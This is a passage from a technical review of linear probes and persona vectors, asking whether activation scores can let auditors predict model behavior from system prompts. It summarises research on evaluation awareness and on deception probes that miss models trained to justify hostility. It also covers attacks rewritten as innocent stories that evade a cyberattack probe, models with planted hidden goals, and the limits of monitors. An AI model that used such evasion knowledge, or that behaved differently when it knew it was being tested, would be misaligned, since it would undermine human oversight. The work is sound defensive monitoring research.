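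Some of the gain may come from the probe's small number of inputs rather than from personas. One of the training sets had only 84 examples, and a probe with three inputs is much less prone to overfitting than one with 3,072, whichever three directions it uses. Mahadik and Skapars included random directions as a control for the combined version, and conclude overall that persona vectors give probes a useful starting point. They applied their probes to answers the model had already written, so the study covers detecting deception and sycophancy but not predicting them from a prompt's activations.

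### A direction built from another wording

A direction also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The usual method is a difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each framing and paired every test version with every ordinary-use version, which gave 36 directions per model. The task text was identical across framings.

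Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. When the framings differed, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The choice of framing was enough to reverse a study's conclusion about how evaluation awareness changes with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and the evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the framing. It was positive for 21 of the 36 framings and negative for the other 15. Each framing gave a similar trend on separate halves of the test items, even though correlations over four models are normally too unstable to trust. Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Two other model families showed the same general pattern with different magnitudes.

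Persona vectors are less exposed to this problem because the standard recipe averages over five pairs of prompts. Suppose any two single-framing directions have the same length and a cosine similarity of c. The averages of two separate sets of k such directions then have a cosine similarity of

kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

With c = 0.37 and k = 5, this is about 0.75, so two research groups that each wrote five pairs of prompts could get vectors about 42 degrees apart. Persona vectors may do better, since they come from answers that a judge has checked for the trait, while Noël's directions come from the prompts themselves. But truth directions come from plain statements, and *Representations in Motion* (2026) notes that even these do not always carry over cleanly to new phrasings.

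### Persona effects in new models

Researchers can test portability without measuring activations. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much the log odds of one answer over another shifted. They tested 57 attributes, from age and religion to sleep quality, on seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has only been pretrained, and a version trained further to follow instructions.

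Let x be an attribute's effect on one question in the base model and y its effect after the further training. A gain g is a multiplier that predicts one from the other:

predicted y = g·x

The simplest account of training, which the researchers call shared scaling, uses a single gain for every attribute. A more detailed account fits a separate gain for each attribute in each of three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgments), or 171 gains in all. The researchers fitted both on 181 questions and scored their predictions on 45 new ones with

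Q² = 1 − Σ(y − predicted y)² / Σy²

They weighted the sums so that no category of attributes or questions dominated. Q² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assuming that personas have no effect. They report differences in points, where one point is 0.01.

In two of the seven pairs, separate gains predicted the new questions significantly better than shared scaling did, by 3.1 points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5. Even in OLMo-3, the typical error fell only from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds. Shared scaling alone had a Q² between about 0.62 and 0.79, which suggests that training changes persona effects in large part by making them all stronger or weaker together.

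To test portability between models, Zhou and colleagues borrowed the 171 gains from one pair and used them to predict another. They fitted one multiplier β to the new pair, to allow for a difference in overall strength:

predicted y = β·g(borrowed)·x

In 40 of the 42 transfers, the borrowed gains predicted worse than a single shared gain fitted to the new pair, and in 29 the difference was statistically significant. When the researchers instead used (u + v·g(borrowed))·x, which reduces to a single shared gain when v = 0, no transfer did significantly worse. But the median improvement over the shared gain was only 0.03 points, so the borrowed pattern added almost nothing.

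A rough calculation shows why borrowing gains is usually worse than shared scaling. Suppose the gains in both pairs vary around their average by the same proportion s, and these variations have a correlation of r. Shared scaling ignores the variation in the new pair, which gives a squared error of about s². Borrowed gains capture that variation only as far as the two patterns match, and they add variation of their own, so their squared error is about 2(1 − r)s². Borrowing therefore helps only if r is above 0.5, but the median correlation across model pairs was 0.24. Noise in the estimates of the borrowed gains can't explain much of the loss. The researchers estimated that, in the significant cases, it accounted for a median of 8% of the gap between borrowing gains and fitting new ones.

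Applying persona effects measured in one instruction-following model directly to another, without using base models, also worked only moderately well. With a single multiplier fitted to the new model, the median Q² was 0.47. The highest value, 0.70, was between Tülu and Llama-3.1, which share a base model.

### New wordings and longer profiles

Zhou and colleagues next kept the models the same and changed the prompt, either by rewording it or by replacing only the four sample questions and answers before the real question. The table shows how many points higher Q² was when they fitted new gains to the changed prompt instead of reusing the old gains with one multiplier.

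| Model pair | New wording | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 3.63 | 0.84 |
| OLMo-3 | 3.91 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.57 | 0.94 |
| Tülu | 3.32 | 0.87 |

Refitting the gains was significantly better than reusing the old ones in all six pairs after rewording, but only in OLMo-3 after a change of examples. With new examples, the old gains still outperformed shared scaling in four of the six pairs.

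The original prompt addressed the model as the person and asked what it would choose, while the reworded one described a respondent in the third person and asked for that respondent's selection. Playing a character and predicting a character's answer may be different tasks for a model, so a milder rewording might have a smaller effect. The examples were neutral demonstrations of the answer format, so their small effect is not evidence about histories that demonstrate a persona.

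The old and new gains looked almost identical when the researchers computed their correlation without subtracting the averages (0.97 to 0.99). The correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once they subtracted them. Nearly all the gains are positive, so without the subtraction, two sets of gains look alike simply because both lie well above zero.

A correlation computed without subtracting the averages can be misleading. Suppose two attributes each have an effect of 1 in the base model, with old gains of 1.1 and 0.9 and new gains of 0.9 and 1.1. This correlation is 0.98, even though the old and new gains differ from their average in exactly opposite ways. Shared scaling predicts 1 for both attributes and is off by 0.1 each time. The best rescaling of the old gains predicts about 1.08 and 0.88, which is off by about 0.2 each time and has about four times the squared error.

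The figures in the study could arise in a less extreme case. If gains typically differ from their average by a fifth of that average, true correlations of 0.15 and 0.63 appear as 0.97 and 0.99 when the averages aren't subtracted. Cosine similarities between activations can mislead in the same way if the activations share a large common component.

A trait also had less effect when it was part of a longer description. In base models, changing one trait inside a full persona profile moved the log odds only 2% to 10% as much as changing it in a one-sentence persona. The researchers could not tell whether the drop came from the other details in the profile, its length or the position of the trait. Effects this small are also sensitive to rounding errors in the model's arithmetic, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

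All of these tests predict behavior from behavior, so they can't show why a persona effect changes. In the readout formula, the effect of switching from one persona to another is w·(h₁ − h₂). A new wording could change how far the persona moves the activation, or it could change w, the direction that matters for the answer. If only the movement changed, a score computed from activations with fixed weights would still predict the answers, and it would carry over to new wordings better than any gain measured from behavior. The score would also fail if w changed. Recording activations during the same experiment would help show whether the movement or w had changed.

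### How long a trait direction lasts in training

The models that Zhou and colleagues compared differ in pretraining and later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows the same directions through the training of one model, OLMo-3-7B. They computed persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 saved versions of the model. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the description.

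Researchers could compute the first trait vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have existed earlier, but the model could not yet write the coherent examples of the traits needed to compute them. Humor developed much more slowly than evil and was still hard to steer at the end of pretraining.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet they could still steer the finished instruction-following model. A similarity of 0.3 is substantial in a space of several thousand dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. If only the part of an early vector that lies along the final vector affected the trait, the early vector should steer about 30% as strongly as the final one at the same strength. This is consistent with the finding that vectors from later in pretraining generally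 had larger effects.

Later training changed the slope, or how much a given vector shifts behavior, more than the direction. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the vectors' effect on impoliteness only. Direct preference optimization, which came next, weakened their effect on evil and sycophancy. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were similar for most traits. But evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its instruction-following version, so directions found early in training do not always keep working.

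Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared three ways of eliciting the evil trait from a base model: describing Alex, writing dialogue for him and narrating his actions. The table shows how much each vector raised the judge's score for evil, out of 100, in each kind of text. Without steering, the scores were between 1 and 2.

| Source of the vector | Description | Dialogue | Narration |
|---|---|---|---|
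| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every vector worked to some extent in every format, although the dialogue vector's effect on narration was not statistically significant. The size of the effect depended much more on the format of the steered text than on the source of the vector. All three vectors affected dialogue most, and the narration vector steered dialogue better than the dialogue vector did. The direction carried over between formats far better than its slope did.

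Related models can sometimes share a direction. The model gpt-oss-20b refuses to write the examples needed to compute a direction for the evil trait, but Zeng and colleagues report that a vector borrowed from a related fine-tuned model can recover it. Some refusals remained, and these arose in the model's written reasoning before its answer. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the pattern of which traits a model shows naturally and which it resists also carries over to other models.

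## What an auditor of prompts could conclude from a linear score

An auditor can judge a prompt by reading it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, read the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. A language model picked out instructions that might protect users or work against them, and trained annotators screened its suggestions. Three experts labelled an instruction problematic only if they all agreed. Of the 88 products, 34 had at least one problematic instruction, such as an order never to admit to being an AI. This kind of audit shows which instructions a prompt contains, but not how often the model will follow them.

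An auditor could in principle get that rate from a linear score by running the prompt through the model once and applying the readout formula, without generating any answers. The argument for this has six premises, and some uses of the score need fewer of them than others.

1. The activations contain the relevant information before the answer begins. Every use needs this.
2. The score tracks the log odds of the behavior. Ranking prompts by risk needs only a score that rises with the log odds, but estimating a rate also needs the right slope and constant.
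3. The relation holds for prompts unlike those used to fit it. Every use needs this too, and flagging prompts above a fixed threshold also needs the constant b to stay the same.
4. Small errors in the score cause only small errors in the predicted behavior. This matters for estimating a rate and for forecasting how many shots will change the behavior.
5. Effects add. An auditor needs this to check a long prompt in parts, or to forecast how a persona prompt and a history will combine.
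6. No important behavior lies outside the chosen directions. This is needed only to certify that a prompt is safe, which also requires most of the other premises.

### Reading behavior before the answer

A probe that recognizes dangerous requests doesn't necessarily predict dangerous answers, because the model may refuse. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Latent Safety Probes*. In one example, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declined. A probe for harmful requests scored the prompt 0.998, while a probe for unsafe answers scored it 0.069.

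In Li and colleagues' main comparison, probes detected harmful requests better than a pool of three judge models did (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.90). The probes identified unsafe answers about as well as the judges (0.83 against 0.84), even though the judges could read the answers. Some requests appeared in both the training and test data, so Li and colleagues ran a second study without this overlap. They trained new probes to predict whether the answer would be unsafe from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The AUROC was 0.983 in Llama and 0.889 to 0.938 in three other models. Among harmful requests alone, it was still 0.973 in Llama, so the probe was not just detecting harmful requests.

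This is good evidence that a linear score can predict refusal, but the evidence for persona prompts is weaker. When the model's persona varied, the original probes predicted better than answer length alone in only one of four model families.

The labels for unsafe answers came from judge models, which make mistakes. A stricter test is to train a model to show a behavior in a way that reveals the correct label. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this for evaluation awareness in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its final answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The marker responded to the prompt as intended. On a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default, in 94.3% when the system prompt announced an evaluation, and almost never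 when the system prompt said there was no evaluation.

The researchers then tried to predict the marker from activations just before the model began to reason. They fitted ten linear probes to the original model, so none used any information about the marker. Four were contrast directions between test and ordinary-use prompts, like Noël's. The table shows the AUC (also called AUROC) for the best probe and one of the contrast directions.

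| Test set | Best probe | Contrast direction |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The medians for all four contrast directions were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing. BBH inflates the best probe's median, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the best probe's median would be 0.527. Two more elaborate methods did not do much better. The Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes likely, had a median of 0.717. An Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, had a median of 0.632.

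On WildChat, the contrast direction in the table predicted the marker no better than chance, but steering along it toward evaluation raised the marker's frequency from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way reduced it to 0.9%. A direction can affect behavior without explaining why the model treats one prompt as a test and another as an ordinary request. An auditor therefore can't infer from successful steering that a score can rank prompts.

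Donnelly and colleagues tested only one trained model, and their probes may have failed because the extra training moved the relevant directions. A probe trained on the marker might have succeeded. But an auditor looking for an unknown behavior has no labels for it, so a test without those labels is closer to the auditor's situation.

More varied training data can help. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false, and tested them on models with planted hidden goals. When two models gave the same denial of having a goal, one falsely and one truthfully, a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. This was one of the study's best results, and the probe was a small transformer that took in many layers and tokens after the denial. The activations clearly contained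 the information, but a linear score at the end of the prompt might not have captured it.

### Information that does not reach the answer

A probe can also detect something that the model fails to act on. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches and asked which of eight relations, such as parallel, held between two elements. Linear probes on the same models' activations scored 0.683 to 0.725 on macro-F1, an accuracy-like score averaged over the eight relations, while the models' own answers scored 0.028 to 0.344. Guessing scores about 0.125.

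Part of the gap came from the models' preference for certain labels: Mistral-7B gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such preferences raised the models' scores, but only to between 0.142 and 0.380. Steering toward "parallel" changed at most 7% of answers to that label, which was no better than steering with random vectors. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 examples raised their scores to between 0.637 and 0.699, though the training may have taught them new features as well as how to use existing ones. Liang and colleagues recommend checking a model's outputs directly instead of relying on what a probe can decode.

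Their probes learned the correct relation, not the answer the model would give. A probe trained to detect whether a prompt describes a hostile character has the same weakness. An auditor can avoid it by training the probe on the model's behavior, as Li and colleagues did in their second study, but must then generate and label answers for the training prompts.

Even when the information does reach the output, the constant b may be wrong. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered Yes every time because the logit of Yes was always higher than the logit of No. The size of that difference still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe.

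Adding four worked examples to the prompt brought the average difference close to zero and raised accuracy from 50% to 82%, while largely preserving the order of the differences. In the readout formula, the examples mainly changed the constant b. Villuri and colleagues found the same pattern across 90 combinations of models, wordings and answer labels. Accuracy depended closely on the constant, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the ranking of conclusions changed much less.

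An auditor may therefore need a different threshold for each prompt format. The case for using activations is also weaker when the answer is a single word, because the probe's AUC in the 8-billion-parameter version of the model was only 0.008 higher than that of the logits, which are easier to read.

A score can separate two kinds of prompts and still correlate only weakly with a model's behavior. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) projected prompts onto a direction for evaluation awareness in six models. At the best layer, the projection separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But the projection's rank correlation with how much each answer expressed awareness of a test never exceeded 0.19.

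At least 93.9% of the answers expressed no awareness, which limits the possible correlation. If a fraction p of answers shows a behavior, a perfect ranking has a rank correlation of √(3p(1−p)). For Qwen3-32B, where p was about 5.3%, this maximum is 0.39, and the measured peak of 0.188 was nearly half of it. That doesn't show the score is useful, however, because random directions reached a peak of 0.134 in the same model.

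### New kinds of prompt

Prompts submitted for an audit will often differ from the ones used to fit the score, and a difference in length alone can make the score unreliable. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used only short prompts to train probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of code.

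The failure comes from averaging the score over all tokens. Suppose an attack of 1,000 tokens scores 10 at each token and ordinary code scores 0. The attack alone averages 10, but a 900,000-token prompt that contains it among ordinary code averages about 0.01. A many-shot history would be diluted less because its examples fill the context, but an auditor could easily miss one harmful clause in a long system prompt.

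Scoring prompts by the maximum of a running average instead of the overall mean reduced the share of long attacks the probe missed to 1.7%, but it also led the probe to flag 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests uses learned weights to average over windows of ten tokens, then takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. Reliable monitoring of long prompts may therefore require a score that isn't a fixed weighted sum of activations.

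A change of subject can matter as much as a change of length. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a general truthfulness probe to detect made-up citations. The probe's AUROC reached 0.95 in the best layers on its own kind of data, but did not exceed 0.528 in any of 33 layers on citations. A probe trained on citations did work, so an auditor who had only the general probe would have wrongly concluded that the activations contained no sign of fabrication. Worse, the chakra conversation in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment reversed a probe's ranking.

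*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos can disrupt probes that use a single token, but the disturbance fades within a few tokens, so reading the activation slightly later avoids most of the problem. Rounding differences between computers are less of a concern. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that they changed fewer than one verdict in a thousand when probes read the prompt. They had more effect during generation, because they sometimes changed the words the model wrote. One practical advantage of scoring a prompt rather than an answer is therefore that rounding affects the result less.

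### How errors in the score become errors in the rate

Suppose a score predicts the log odds of bad behavior to within 1, 95% of the time. If the score is near 0, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, which is too wide a range to be much use. If the score is near −4, the true rate could be between 0.7% and 4.7%. That range is only four percentage points wide, but across a million conversations it is the difference between about 7,000 bad ones and 47,000.

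For comparison, an auditor who samples n answers can estimate the log odds of an answer with probability p with a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1−p)), so a 95% range of ±1 requires roughly 3.84/(p(1−p)) samples.

| Log odds | Rate | Range with an error of ±1 | Answers needed for similar precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27–73% | 15 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.7–4.7% | 220 |
| −7 | 0.09% | 0.03–0.25% | 4,200 |

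For common behaviors, an auditor would do better to sample a few dozen answers than to use the score, though no single sample size suits every case. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) repeatedly drew smaller samples from 300 simulated answers and found that estimates varied more for a prompt that led to many different answers than for one that nearly always led to the same two. The score could save far more work on rare behaviors, but its predictions are also hardest to check there. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which evaluates ways of finding rare responses, notes that most methods spend their computing effort on generating many answers.

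An error of ±1 may also be optimistic. In OLMo-3, Zhou and colleagues' best predictions of persona effects, which used behavior in another version of the model instead of activations, had a typical error of about 1.0 in log odds. If errors are normally distributed, the 95% range is about ±2, so when the predicted rate is 1.8%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 12%.

Errors in the score can bias an estimate even when they are equally likely in both directions. If half of the prompts with a score of −4 have true log odds of −3 and the other half −5, their average rate of bad answers is 2.7%, not 1.8%. An auditor who ignored the error would underestimate the number of bad answers by a third. Calibrating predicted rates against observed ones can correct this, but the correction may not carry over to new prompts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used a probe to predict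 whether a model's forecasts of news events would be correct. The probe's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 4.4 percentage points on familiar sources, but by 6.4 and 14.0 points on two new ones.

The error also affects forecasts of many-shot behavior. In the earlier example with a crossover at 64 shots, an error of ±1 in the starting log odds would put the crossover anywhere from 36 to 100 shots. The auditor would still have to sample at several history lengths to find the slope.

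### Checking a prompt in parts

The average system prompt in *AISPA*'s collection grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 by the end of 2025. An auditor of prompts this long might want to score each clause separately and add up the scores. This would show which clause causes a problem, and let a company approve a standard template once instead of every time a customer adds to it.

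Measurements of prompt effects offer only limited support for adding up the effects of separate clauses. The effects of short wording changes were roughly additive in one large study, but some pairs of persona vectors suppressed both traits. Some real instructions are designed to change the effect of others. One prompt that Lin and colleagues examined tells the model to "allow users to override your default behavior" with new instructions. This clause has no obvious effect on harmful answers by itself, but it could weaken every clause in the same prompt that forbids them.

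An auditor can test every pair of clauses in a short prompt, but a prompt with 40 clauses has 780 pairs, and some interactions may involve three or more clauses. Even if the effects of ten clauses were additive, an independent error of 0.3 in each score would produce an error of about 0.95 in their sum.

An auditor can avoid most of these difficulties by scoring the whole prompt at once. This takes one pass through the model and doesn't require assuming that the effects of clauses add. Scores for separate clauses can still suggest which one to remove, and a second pass without that clause would check this. Approving a template in advance is harder, because the auditor can't score additions that nobody has written yet.

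### Behavior outside the chosen directions

A low score for malice doesn't mean a prompt is safe, since it might still produce flattery or bad medical advice. An auditor can add a direction for each known problem, but each one takes work, and some traits have no usable direction. Zeng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b refused to portray evil, and that five others of their 53 traits were not strongly present in the model and barely responded to steering. Testing a full range of layers and steering strengths took about ten GPU-hours per trait.

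Even a trait on the list can take a form that its direction doesn't detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two models trained to behave with equal hostility. One hid its hostility, and the other justified it. Deception probes distinguished the first model from an ordinary one but failed to distinguish the second, whose activations showed no sign of the conflict that the probes detect. A persona prompt that presents harm as a duty could have the same effect, though the study trained the models to be hostile instead of prompting them.

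Prompt writers may also try to get a low score. Li and colleagues found that tiny changes to the activations, chosen with full access to their safety probes, could almost completely reverse the probes' rankings. This is a worst case, because nobody can make such changes by editing a prompt. Kramár and colleagues ran a more realistic test by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite attacks as innocent-looking stories. The probe they selected missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

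An auditor therefore cannot use any collection of linear scores to certify that a prompt is safe. At most, the auditor could certify that particular behaviors are rare on a specified set of requests, and direct sampling would provide better evidence for that.

### Combining scores, reading and sampling

Flagging is a more modest goal than certification, but how well it works depends heavily on how common bad prompts are. Suppose 1% of an auditor's 10,000 prompts are bad. A score with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90 of the 100 bad prompts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 15% of the 585 flagged prompts are bad, even though the score's error rates look low. The score is still useful, because the auditor can find 90% of the bad prompts by examining less than 6% of the collection.

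A second check on the flagged prompts can remove many of the false alarms. If a model that reads the prompts has the same sensitivity and specificity as the score, and its errors are unrelated to the score's, it will still flag 81 of the bad prompts and about 25 of the harmless ones. More than three-quarters of the remaining flags would be correct, but the auditor would miss 19 bad prompts instead of 10. The second check will help less if the model and the score make errors on the same prompts, such as a novelist's instructions for playing a villain.

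*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows, in a simple grammatical task, how much it matters whether two monitors make unrelated errors. An activation-based monitor found every target but raised some false alarms, while a handwritten rule raised none. Requiring both to agree eliminated the false alarms without missing any targets. Accepting a flag from either brought no improvement, because the rule found nothing the activation monitor had missed. An auditor who is more worried about missed prompts than false alarms should look for a second method that catches different cases, and examine anything either method flags.

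To save compute, researchers have tested letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to a language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined probes with more compute-intensive monitors this way. In the Gemini experiments, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone while sending about 8% of prompts to the larger model, although the margins of error overlapped. This comparison counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks, so an auditor with different priorities might choose other thresholds. Li and colleagues needed to send 35% of cases to their judge models to keep 99% of the judges' AUROC, and they chose that share using the same data they tested it on.

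The low-compute first step could use the uncertainty of the model's output instead of a probe on its activations. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted when a model's answers to physics questions would be sensitive to misleading shortcuts. A probe had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for an uncertainty measure, and the difference was not statistically significant. At a 10% false-positive rate, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive cases and the uncertainty measure missed 64%. A language model asked to judge the questions without any examples did no better than chance (0.480).

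Access to activations can reveal problems that ordinary testing misses. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) found substantial bias in some models after tests of inputs and outputs had shown little. But *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent tools for finding behaviors planted in other models, and the most successful tools used only inputs and outputs. Tools that used activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models and made almost no difference for another. These behaviors were trained into the weights, so the tools might rank differently for behaviors caused by a prompt.

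A sensible auditor would score every prompt, have a model or a person read the flagged ones, and sample answers wherever the text leaves the behavior in doubt. The auditor should also examine a random sample of the unflagged prompts, since otherwise nobody would notice a whole class of bad prompts with low scores. This check requires a large sample when misses are rare. In the example, 10 bad prompts remain among 9,415 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 300 would contain none of them 72% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to examine about 2,400.
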